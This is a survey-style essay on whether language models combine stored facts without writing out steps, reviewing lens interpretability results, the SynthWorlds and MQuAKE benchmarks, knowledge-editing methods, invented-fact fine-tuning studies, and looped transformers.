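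For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the intermediate concept made the matching new answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model used the concept to find the answer.

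Countries were the easiest concepts to swap. The same swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely shown the original concept. Number words were the hardest to swap, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens represents them badly.

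### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A bridge entity can be readable inside the model without affecting the answer. The Anthropic team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and set different tasks for each. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all the tasks. When the researchers replaced it with "French" and asked for the country's currency before the euro, the answer changed from the peseta to the franc. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

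The same could happen with the Kurosawa question, because Kurosawa's name probably brings up "Japan" in the middle layers whatever the question is, even one about how many films he made. Finding "Japan" there and "yen" at the end therefore fits both a model that looks up Japan's currency and one that has learned to link Kurosawa directly with the yen. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for looped models. The researchers could see the next entity in a chain forming while the current one was still present, but they treat whether the current one drives the next look-up as a separate question that needs an intervention.

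It is equally risky to conclude that a bridge entity is absent because a lens doesn't show it. The Anthropic team also gave the model text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the team asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared. The model had been using the information in a form that the lens couldn't detect.

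Some of these gaps come from how the tools work. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both read one token at a time. A director's name usually takes several tokens, and a first name such as "Martin" fits many people. The director may be missing in Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task because the model goes directly from the film to the birth year, or because it represents the director in a way that doesn't resemble the start of a name. They got similar results with a version of Patchscopes and supported their readings with interventions, which makes a direct route more likely. But they acknowledge that their methods decode only some of what a model represents.

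Anthropic's results suggest that the part of a representation the lens cannot read matters less for two-hop questions than for line lengths. The team built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the readable part. In another experiment, they erased the ten strongest readable concepts at each token. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero but left most ordinary text prediction intact. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

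### Does a direct mapping count as reasoning?

Suppose a model maps any person directly to the currency of that person's country, never represents the country, and is always right. This can reasonably be called reasoning. The model reaches the right conclusion from what it has been given, even for people it has never had to answer about, and that is what we want reasoning to do. A direct mapping can be more than a list of memorised answers, since the shifts that Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted worked to some degree on examples they had left out. People also skip steps when an inference becomes familiar. Someone who grew up in Dallas can name Austin as the state capital without first thinking "Texas". Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's basic steps are whatever its training has represented well, and that it composes only the rest.

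The argument against counting a direct route as multi-hop reasoning is that the model's answer doesn't depend on the two facts, Kurosawa's country and that country's currency. The model would say "yen" for Kurosawa even if it had no record of Japan's currency. It also couldn't reuse what it had learned. A model that goes from a book to its author, and from the author to a birth year, can also answer a question about the author's birthplace if it knows that fact, while a model with only a direct route from book to birth year has to learn a new route for each question.

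These routes also need more resources as chains get longer, like the lookup tables described earlier. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that stores everything within k hops of an entity in that entity's embedding, whose size grows with the number of relations raised to the power k. A transformer that looks up the facts in sequence avoids this growth.

Which answer is better depends on what "always right" covers. The direct mapping is right about every person as the world is now, and no set of ordinary questions could distinguish it from a model that goes through the country. But it would be wrong if Japan changed its currency, like the stored answer about the Olympics. Saying that a model has combined two facts implies that it would still be right after such a change, so a direct mapping shouldn't count as evidence for that claim, however accurate it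 is. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect models that compute the intermediate result to handle new cases better, but they didn't test this.

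## What happens when names or facts are changed

Researchers can test whether a model identifies Japan as an intermediate step before answering "the yen" by changing names or facts and seeing which answers change. Some rename every entity but keep the facts the same, so the model can't rely on what it remembers about Japan. Others keep the names, change one fact, and ask questions whose answers depend on it.

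### The same facts under invented names

*SynthWorlds* turns about 161,000 Wikidata facts into two sets of linked pages, one with real names and one with invented names. The first set has a page on the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935. In the second set, the same page is about Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974, and the wording is otherwise nearly identical.

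The team built the two worlds in four steps:

1. A program started from popular Wikipedia topics and collected neighbouring entities until it had a dense network.
2. A language model invented a name of the right type for each person, place and organisation. Related names stay consistent, so if Vancouver becomes Metronis, George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates move by 39 years.
3. A language model wrote the pages with invented names first, because it knows nothing about Metronis and so can't add facts of its own. It then put the real names back in to make the second set.
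4. The team told a model that each invented page described a real entity under a false name, and asked it to guess which. They removed every page it identified.

The worlds come with two tasks. One is to answer 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts from different pages, such as where the chairperson of Princess Sirindhorn's family lives. (The family is the House of Mahidol, its chairperson is King Vajiralongkorn, and the answer is the Grand Palace.) The other is to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps.

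For both tasks, the team calculates a knowledge advantage gap:

KA = performance with real names − performance with invented names

The table shows the results for two of the models. Answers that share words with the right one get partial credit. The models can write out their reasoning in every condition, so even the closed-book scores don't measure latent reasoning.

| What the model had | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
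|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Pages from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Searches alternating with written steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Ten pages, including all the needed ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

Without search, GPT-5-mini scores 21.6 with real names and 0.2 with invented ones, a gap of 21.4 points. A single search adds 28.2 points with real names and 24.2 with invented ones, which widens the gap to 25.4. Alternating searches with written steps adds another 4.5 points with real names and 13.7 with invented ones, which narrows the gap to 16.2. The gap disappears when the model gets the right pages.

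The last row is the most useful for judging reasoning. GPT-5-mini scored about 90 on chains of facts about invented people and places, so it can combine facts it is given. Some models did better with invented names than with real ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored 82.8 and 73.6, respectively. The team suggests that memorized facts about the real entities distract a model from the text it is given.

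The team attributes most of the gap in the two search conditions to the search itself. For GPT-5-mini, one search found 56% of the needed pages when the names were real and 45% when they were invented. But with real names, a model can also fill in a missing page from memory, and the scores don't show how much this adds.

Memorized facts also help models navigate. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links on each page, it reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% of cases with invented names. Adding the text of the pages raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%. With links only and real names, 48% of its steps mentioned something that had not yet appeared on any page. For example, one model looking for the Brussels area chose a link to Ghent, relying on the memorized fact that Ghent is in Belgium.

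### What the gap doesn't separate

In closed-book answering, the gap between scores with real and invented names measures memory in general. A model can't answer a question about the invented Yardley Raleth Quor from memory, so its score with invented names is close to zero however well it reasons, and the gap is roughly its score with real names. Like any closed-book score, GPT-5-mini's 21.6 may include answers reached by combining facts, answers the model had stored, and guesses.

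The gap may also partly reflect familiarity with the names rather than knowledge of facts about them. The search tool in these experiments uses a language model to index the pages, and it may handle "Vancouver" better than "Metronis" even when no fact about Vancouver matters. A third world, with real names shuffled among entities of the same type, could help separate the two effects. The page about Mumbai might then be headed "Lyon". If searches worked as well in this world as in the real one, familiarity would explain the part of the gap that comes from search. Low scores would be harder to interpret, because a model might keep placing Lyon in France.

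### Changing one fact

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it gives Grace Chihana, the invented politician from an earlier example, as Malawi's head of government, then asks it who leads the country where the poet Jack Mapanje was born. A model that first retrieves Mapanje's country of birth and then that country's leader will answer "Chihana", but one that has stored a single answer to the whole question will still give the old leader, as in the Olympics example.

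A right answer after an edit is much stronger evidence that the model combined the facts than a right answer before it. No text links Mapanje with Chihana, so the model would otherwise have little reason to name her. The main exception is an edit that makes the model name Chihana in answer to any question about a leader. A tester can check for this by asking the same question about a poet from Zambia.

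Wrong answers say less. The model may have stored the old answer whole, but the edit may also have failed, or damaged something else.

### MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the *MQuAKE* benchmark from chains of two to four Wikidata triples, sampled using 37 common relations and well-known entities. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question for each chain. A program then changed one or more facts in each chain and followed the new chain to find the new answer.

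One chain starts from the film *WALL-E*. Its creator, Andrew Stanton, works for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. The program changes the creator to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the employer of WALL-E's creator now has its headquarters in Beijing. A second part of the benchmark uses 1,868 questions about real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as the British prime minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

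They tested four ways of editing a model's parameters. Fine-tuning simply continues training on the new fact, here in one layer only. MEND uses a second network that has learned to turn an edit into parameter changes. ROME looks for the layer where a fact seems to be stored and rewrites part of its MLP, and MEMIT does the same across several layers. These are the results for GPT-J, in percent, with the edits for one question at a time:

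| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every single fact in the chain right | Multi-hop question right | Multi-hop question right with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J recalled every fact in 91.3% of the chains but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly, down from 40.5% before the edits. This was under lenient scoring, which required a right answer to only one of each question's three versions. On the real-world changes, GPT-J gave the new fact every time when asked directly, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3%.

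Zhong and colleagues conclude that these editing methods hard-code a fact in one place without connecting it to the other information stored in the model. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but also with the model having stored many of its original answers whole and so never having used the facts that the edits changed.

### Old answers that survive an edit

Ju and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by sorting the errors. They edited GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B with MEND, ROME and MEMIT, then asked three versions of each of 3,000 MQuAKE questions. They put failures into three groups: the model had not learned the edited facts, had learned them but still gave the old answer, or had learned them but gave a different wrong answer. They attribute the second group to shortcuts.

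With MEMIT on GPT-J, the model had not learned the edits in 33.4% of cases. In 19.2% of all cases it knew the new facts but gave the old answer at least once, and in 51.5% it knew them but gave another wrong answer at least once. A case can count toward both figures because each question has three versions. Among cases where the model had learned the edits, then, about 29% produced the old answer and 77% produced a different error. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of the failures to shortcuts, but their percentages appear to be shares of all cases.

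The old answers came up most consistently when the head entity and the original answer often occur together in Wikipedia, as expected if the models were using a shortcut. For questions whose head entity and answer occur together more than ten times, Ju and colleagues also set the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers to zero. In LLaMA 2 edited with MEMIT, old answers then fell from 29.3% to 22.1% of cases, but right answers rose only from 17.5% to 20.1%. Many of the old answers must have been replaced by other errors, so the shortcut was often not the only obstacle to a right answer.

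A model that gives the old answer after an edit isn't necessarily using a shortcut either. If it has a second copy of the fact in its later layers, as Johnston and colleagues suggest, an edit in an earlier layer might change the copy it uses to answer "Who leads Malawi?" but not the copy it uses for a question about Mapanje. The model would then combine two facts correctly, one of them out of date, but Ju and colleagues would count the answer as a shortcut.

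*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a set-up suited to testing whether edits fail on multi-hop questions because they miss some copies of a fact. Its experiments edit GPT-J at different layers, with varying numbers of redundant edits. They report separate scores for 240 two-hop questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second. If missed copies are the problem, edits to the second fact should fail more often, and repeating them in later layers should help.

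### Side effects of editing a leader

An edit can also change facts that it should leave alone. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* introduces CLaRE, a way to predict where this will happen before anyone edits the model. It runs the model on a sentence about each of two facts and takes the internal state at the last word of the subject, in the deepest of the layers that seem to store facts. The score is the cosine similarity of the two states:

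CLaRE(i, j) = (h_i · h_j) / (‖h_i‖ ‖h_j‖)

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors for the two facts, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction.

The researchers checked these scores against the measured side effects of five editing methods on three models. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92, and side effects grew sharply once the similarity passed about 0.7. They then counted, for each fact in a collection of 11,427, how many others were above that threshold:

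| Fact | GPT2-XL | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government of Spain | 296 | 66 |
| Head of government of Poland | 242 | 89 |
| Currency of Spain | 233 | 43 |
| Currency of Ukraine | 203 | 58 |

The lists give these counts as the number of facts that each fact "affects", but they count facts at risk of changing. The figure of 296 for Spain's prime minister does not mean that the researchers edited that fact and found 296 changed answers. In one test on GPT2-XL, they changed Denmark's capital to London, and the model's confidence that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden hardly moved, despite a similarity of 0.88 between the two facts. The facts at risk are also different from the logical consequences that MQuAKE tests. If Spain gets a new prime minister, the answer to who leads Picasso's native country should change, but the answer to who leads France should not.

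The counts also depend on the model. In GPT-J, the 50 facts with the highest counts are all about film stars and singers, led by Kate Winslet's citizenship with 1,257. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3, most of the top 50 are about countries, including their leaders, capitals and currencies. The facts that make the easiest test questions are therefore among the most likely to affect other facts when a researcher edits them, which makes a control like the Zambian poet more important.

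### Is the editing method to blame?

A low score after an edit may reflect a poor editing method rather than an inability to combine facts. Some of the evidence for this comes from Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps the new facts in a separate list. The model splits the question into sub-questions and answers each from memory. It then compares each answer with the most relevant entry in the list and corrects the answer if it conflicts with the entry.

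With MeLLo, GPT-J got 38.9% of the questions right, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written steps and 39.5% for the unedited model on the original facts. GPT-J can therefore combine a new fact with old ones if it reads the new fact when it needs it. This result doesn't extend to latent reasoning, because the model writes out each step. MeLLo also depends on finding the right entry, and its score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 questions.

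*PokeMQA* (2023) proposes hop-wise accuracy, a stricter version of the path check that Nguyen and colleagues used. Hop-wise accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain. In the *WALL-E* example, a model would have to name James Watt and the University of Glasgow before Beijing. The measure works only for systems that split a question into sub-questions and answer them in order.

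The best evidence comes from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, which compares editing methods on the same model, Qwen3 32B. Its own method has three steps:

1. Gemini 3 writes a short background story around the new fact, for example how Robert Sterling became chief executive of McDonald's.
2. The model writes questions that need this fact and one it already knows, such as the slogan of the company that Sterling leads.
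3. A copy of the model that can see the story answers the questions. The model then trains to give the same answers, in most cases without seeing the story.

The team compared this with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of training on single-fact questions. One is ordinary fine-tuning, and the other also imitates a copy that has the story. Realistic updates, such as a new official or chief executive, came from MQuAKE's real changes, but with invented people in place of the real ones. Implausible updates came from MQuAKE's artificial changes. For these, the team dropped questions that the unedited model already got wrong. These are the percentages of right answers without written steps:

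| Method | Realistic: new fact, reworded question | Realistic: multi-hop | Realistic: two or three new facts | Implausible: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuning on single facts | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 23.7 |
| Imitation on single facts | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| Imitation on multi-hop questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 89.0 |

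The realistic updates strongly support the objection. After ROME's edits, Qwen3 answered 3.0% of the multi-hop questions, and after ordinary fine-tuning it answered 86.5%. The fine-tuning included no multi-hop questions, so Qwen3 must already have been able to use a newly learned fact in a chain. ROME and MEMIT had barely taught the facts in the first place, as the drop on reworded questions shows. (The team also made all the edits at once, a harder test for ROME than Zhong and colleagues' one question at a time.)

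Implausible edits are harder for a model to use even when it has learned them. After imitation training on single facts, Qwen3 had learned 99.8% of these edits but could use them in only 36.0% of the multi-hop questions. The examples suggest this is partly because the edits conflict with what the model already knew. One edit makes Swedish the official language of Japan, and another marries Harry Kendall Thaw, an American heir who died in 1947, to the living Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj. In its written reasoning, Qwen3 recalled the marriage, called it "fictional" and went back to its earlier knowledge.

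When training had covered only final answers, writing out reasoning steps lowered Qwen3's score on implausible multi-hop questions from 89.0% to 43.6%. On realistic updates, the score stayed at about 94%. Some failures on MQuAKE may therefore come from a model's tendency to reject false statements, which is often a good trait. Entirely invented facts avoid this conflict because they contradict nothing the model has learned.

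The 89.0% and 93.8% for multi-hop training also need caution, because the model practised on questions like those in the test. Scores were similar when the questions were reworded, which rules out memorised sentences but not memorised pairs of facts. If a practice question joined the new leader of Malawi with Jack Mapanje, the model could have memorised that pair, and the training would have created a new shortcut.

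Questions that need two or three new facts are less vulnerable to this, since each practice question was built around one new fact. On them, models given the multi-hop training scored 71.9% without written steps and 99.0% with them, compared with 36.5% and 37.5% for models given ordinary fine-tuning. These percentages are consistent with a set of only about 32 questions, each asked in three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance.

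## Teaching invented facts and testing their combination

An edit that makes Swedish the official language of Japan conflicts with what a model has already learned about Japan. Facts about invented people avoid this conflict and also rule out memorised answers. Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No text states where Russ's spouse was born, so a model that reliably answers such questions must be using both facts in some way.

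Using invented facts changes the earlier Bayes calculation. If a model that doesn't combine the facts can only guess among, say, 200 invented cities, it will be right 0.5% of the time. One right answer then raises the probability that the model combines the facts from 50% to more than 99%, compared with 60% for a currency question that a model could often get right from the sound of a name.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may be bad at combining facts in general, or the researchers may have taught it these facts in a way that made them hard to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans warn against spurious successes, where a right answer comes from memory or a shortcut, and spurious failures, which come from an artificial set-up that differs from the way companies train their leading models.

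### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains like the one above, each running from a person to a spouse to the spouse's birth city. They divided the chains into two groups:

| | 450 demonstrated chains | 243 held-out chains |
|---|---|---|
| Both single facts | In training | In training |
| Two-hop question, answered with written steps | In training | Only in the test |
| Two-hop question, answered at once | In training | Only in the test |

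The demonstrated chains show a model how to combine facts, and the held-out chains test whether it can combine other facts it knows. Each question came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

The team fine-tuned four models on this data: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out their steps, so they had learned the facts and could interpret the questions. All four scored at chance when they had to answer without writing out steps.

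Accuracy can miss a weak tendency towards the right answer, so the team also measured how much probability the two open models gave to the right city. It was about the same as for cities shuffled at random among the questions. Removing the two-hop examples from the training data didn't change this result.

### Two attempted repairs

One possible explanation was the order in which a model stores its facts, since a transformer can't use a fact from an early layer if it finds the bridge entity in a later one. But Balesni and colleagues point out that if a model stored facts at random depths, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order. Accuracy should then be around 50%, far above chance.

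They tested the idea anyway by training Llama 3 8B on the marriages while changing only its first 12 layers, and on the birth cities while changing only the next 12. Then they trained all the layers on the two-hop examples and repeated the sequence once. Accuracy stayed near chance when the model answered without writing out the steps. The test is imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps.

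They also tried rewarding the model for representing Hay internally at the end of a description of Hay, such as "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the chains it trained on but not for the held-out ones. The reward also encouraged the model only to find the bridge entity, not to use it for another look-up, so success on the held-out chains might not have been enough.

### Where the same kind of model succeeds

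Llama 3 8B did better than chance when each training document contained both facts of a chain. It still did when the team put a few sentences about Russ's height and love of bouldering between the two facts. Putting facts about three other chains between them lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance. The above-chance accuracy is weak evidence of reasoning because "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same document, so the model can link them directly.

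The model also scored above chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts for the chain in question and for ten others. No training text could have linked the names, so the model must have combined facts from the prompt, but it didn't have to recall them.

The most informative experiment used one invented fact and one real one. Balesni and colleagues made 17 sets of about 20 facts that link fictional people to real things. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for a property of the real thing, such as who created Nadia's favourite language (Martin Odersky). Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. If all those correct answers came from questions where it knew the real fact, its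 latent composability was about 31% (20/65).

The team regards this as definitive evidence that language models can reason latently. The evidence is strong because the comparison with shuffled answers accounts for guesses that would suit any programming language. But in some sets, the names could give the model a small hint. In one example, Nadia was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

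### How fine-tuning stores a fact

Balesni and colleagues do not explain why a model can go from Nadia to Scala to Odersky but never from Russ to Hay to Showing. Their guess about the failures may help. They suggest the mismatch described earlier, in which a model represents "Hay" one way as an answer and another way in a question. A model has seen Scala in both roles many times, so it may have had more chance to connect them.

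Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tests a version of this explanation. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model which word to say next, while the second hop needs an internal state that resembles the one the model has when it reads about the bridge entity. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen". The target e is the original model's state at "Scala" in the sentence "This is about Scala". Both come from the layer where the model finishes reading the bridge entity for the second hop (layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B). Another term keeps the model's states for phrases about other people from changing. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

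On the half-invented questions from Balesni and colleagues, this more than doubled accuracy:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
| Real entity named in the question | 67% | 66% |

The last row is the ceiling because it needs only the real fact. For Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning scored 50 points below the ceiling, and the new method recovered 32 of those points. So about two thirds of the apparent inability to combine these facts was spurious. The method needs a bridge entity that the model already knows, so the result doesn't show that it would work for Russ and Hay.

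The same distinction affects the scores for edited facts in the previous section. Shi found that models given ordinary fine-tuning answer 81% to 89% of multi-hop questions correctly when the new fact comes last, but only about 30% when the new fact supplies the bridge entity. The higher score is less impressive because the same training left Qwen2.5 7B still giving only 42% of its previously correct answers about other heads of the edited relation. Some of its successes may come from giving the new answer too freely, which the control question about the Zambian poet would detect.

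### Facts that a model has only seen alone

A model fine-tuned on invented facts still has what it learned in earlier training. To control everything a model has seen, researchers train small transformers from scratch on triples made of meaningless symbols. Most follow a design that Boshi Wang and others introduced in 2024.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 triples. The model saw all of them in training. For 95% of the triples, it also saw two-hop questions that used them, 273,600 in all. These triples are in-distribution. The other 5% only ever appeared alone, and they are out-of-distribution. The model, an eight-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, then answered new two-hop questions:

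| Fact in the first hop | Fact in the second hop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in combination | Practised in combination | Reaches 100% after long training |
| Only seen alone | Practised in combination | Improves later in training |
| Practised in combination | Only seen alone | Stays near chance |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Stays near chance |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the second hop. Suppose a model like this learned that Kurosawa was from Japan but saw (Japan, currency used, yen) only as a standalone fact. It could name Japan's currency when asked directly, but it would fail the currency question for Kurosawa and every other Japanese person.

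Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by what the upper layers learn to do:

1. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, which is present by about layer 5. This works whether or not the first fact was practised in combination.
2. When the model trains on a single fact such as Japan's currency, the lower layers find the yen by themselves. The upper layers only have to turn that internal state into an output word.
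3. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive a state for Japan and have to look up the currency. They have learned to do this only for facts that served as second hops in training.

Two findings support this account. A simple linear function reproduces almost exactly what the layers above layer 5 do for single facts, but it fits two-hop questions much less well. Accuracy on the failing questions also rose substantially after the team trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, supplied as internal states, without including any two-hop questions.

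### What counts as practice

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested what training a model needs to use a triple as a second hop. They removed some triples from the second position of every training question but left them everywhere else. The model failed new questions that used those triples as second hops, though it could still use them as first hops. It learned to use a triple as a second hop sooner if the triple had appeared in that position more often.

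The model learned in three stages. It first memorised its training questions, then began to answer new questions that combined facts it had practised in other two-hop questions, and finally answered new questions whose first fact it had only seen alone. It could also reach the second stage by training only on two-hop questions, but this took much longer. A model that fails a single-fact question may therefore still be able to use that fact in a chain.

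Ye and colleagues also found that the bridge entity was readable inside the model in 92% of cases during the memorisation stage, when the model still failed nearly all new questions. Compared with results from pretrained models, this is more direct evidence that a bridge entity can be readable without being used. Similar internal states across different questions leading to the same bridge entity were a better sign of success.

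Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used ordinary sentences instead of symbols. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. The training text contained both biographies and two-hop statements for one group, such as a statement of the birthday of someone's friend, but only biographies for the held-out group. Each person's friend and enemy came from their own group, so no held-out person served as a bridge entity in training.

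Without any two-hop text, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the held-out people and about 1% of two-hop questions. The team tried nine ways of adding two-hop text for the exposed group. The best mix raised two-hop accuracy to 83% for exposed people who were not in the later fine-tuning. For held-out people, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% in nearly every version and never exceeded 2%.

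The results depended heavily on the format of the added text. Sentences that named the friend gave only 8% on their own, while bare triples that left the friend out gave 79%. Karmim and colleagues suggest that text without the friend's name is closer to what the model faces in the test, and conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Even the 83% may partly be recall, because the training text contained two-hop statements about the same people.

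A model can learn to combine facts without practising on two-hop questions about those facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on a smaller world of 200 entities. They showed it each single fact a second time with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact's relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. With this change, the model went from answering almost none to answering all of the questions made only of facts it had never seen in combination.

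They then removed parts of the recipe one at a time:

- When only the unpractised facts appeared in the new format, the model failed on them. It needed to see practised facts in that format too, probably to connect the format with the two-hop questions.
- When only some of the unpractised facts appeared in it, success was partial.
- Without any two-hop training questions, the model couldn't even combine the practised facts.

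The failure in this design therefore comes from how training presents the facts, and the ordinary transformer can do the task. Venuto and Venuto caution that their exact format may not carry over to natural text.

### Running the layers twice

The alternative is to change the model. In a looped transformer, a fact learned in one place is available in both passes through the layers. Zhang and colleagues used four layers twice in place of eight separate ones. They tested two designs on symbols and on natural-language questions made from Wikidata5M, a large set of Wikidata triples with matching text:

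| Looped model and data | Only the second fact unpractised | Both facts unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata text | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata text | 74% | 62% |

These are the two kinds of question the unlooped symbolic model failed. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looping helps in a world of the same size and attributes the improvement to the shared layers.

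*DiscoLoop* (2026) finds, however, that a plain looped model is still far from perfect, especially on unpractised facts, even though the bridge entity is available before the second pass. One problem seems to be that the layers learned their facts from the embeddings of input words, and the state that leaves the first pass needn't resemble one of these embeddings.

The number of two-hop examples matters too. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, gave their models two or four two-hop sentences for each practised fact, compared with 7.2 in the work of Zhang and colleagues. With so few, a plain looped model, an ordinary eight-layer model and the DiscoLoop design each answered at most 1.2% of questions about unpractised entities correctly. Balesni and colleagues had only one two-hop fact for every two single facts in their demonstrated chains, though they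 repeated each two-hop fact in many wordings. They mention this low ratio as a possible reason for their negative result, and add that it is unknown whether ordinary pretraining text has a higher one.

### Training on every word

Most studies of small models train only on the final answer to each question, but companies train language models to predict every word. After "Ann's mother's", for example, the next word could be "birthplace", "employer" or another relation, and a model trained to predict every word has to learn how likely each one is.

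Zhang and Chen tested whether this matters by building Baton, a family of looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second pass in the same form as an input word. When trained only on the answer, two of the three versions got nearly every question about unpractised entities right and stayed at that level. When trained on every word, the best version reached an average peak of 78% over six runs, then fell to 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%.

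During the decline, the models still recalled every fact, and in nearly all runs they still found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. They got worse at the second hop. Further experiments traced this to training on the words before the answer in two-hop sentences, but the exact mechanism is unknown. Testing only the finished model can therefore miss an ability it had earlier in training.

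A study that trains only on answers may therefore make combining facts look easier to learn, or at least to retain, than it is for a language model. The evidence comes from one sentence pattern and very small models, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in real language models.

### How much practice each extra hop needs

The experiments so far use two hops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on chains of up to four, with facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". For each length they looked for the number of training questions that gave at least 80% on new ones. They tried only certain multiples of the two-hop number, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower:

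| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4,000 questions | 20,000 questions |
| Three | 20,000 (5 times as many) | 200,000 (10 times) |
| Four | 80,000 (20 times) | 2,000,000 (100 times) |

The models did not simply memorise the answers. In the smaller world, the model needed to see 80% of the 5,000 possible two-hop questions but only 16% of the 500,000 four-hop ones. However, the number of questions it needed still grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain.

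The task seems to need more training examples because of the number of relation paths, which is 20^k for k hops with 20 relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Each question still combined four facts, so the number of facts does not explain the need for more examples.

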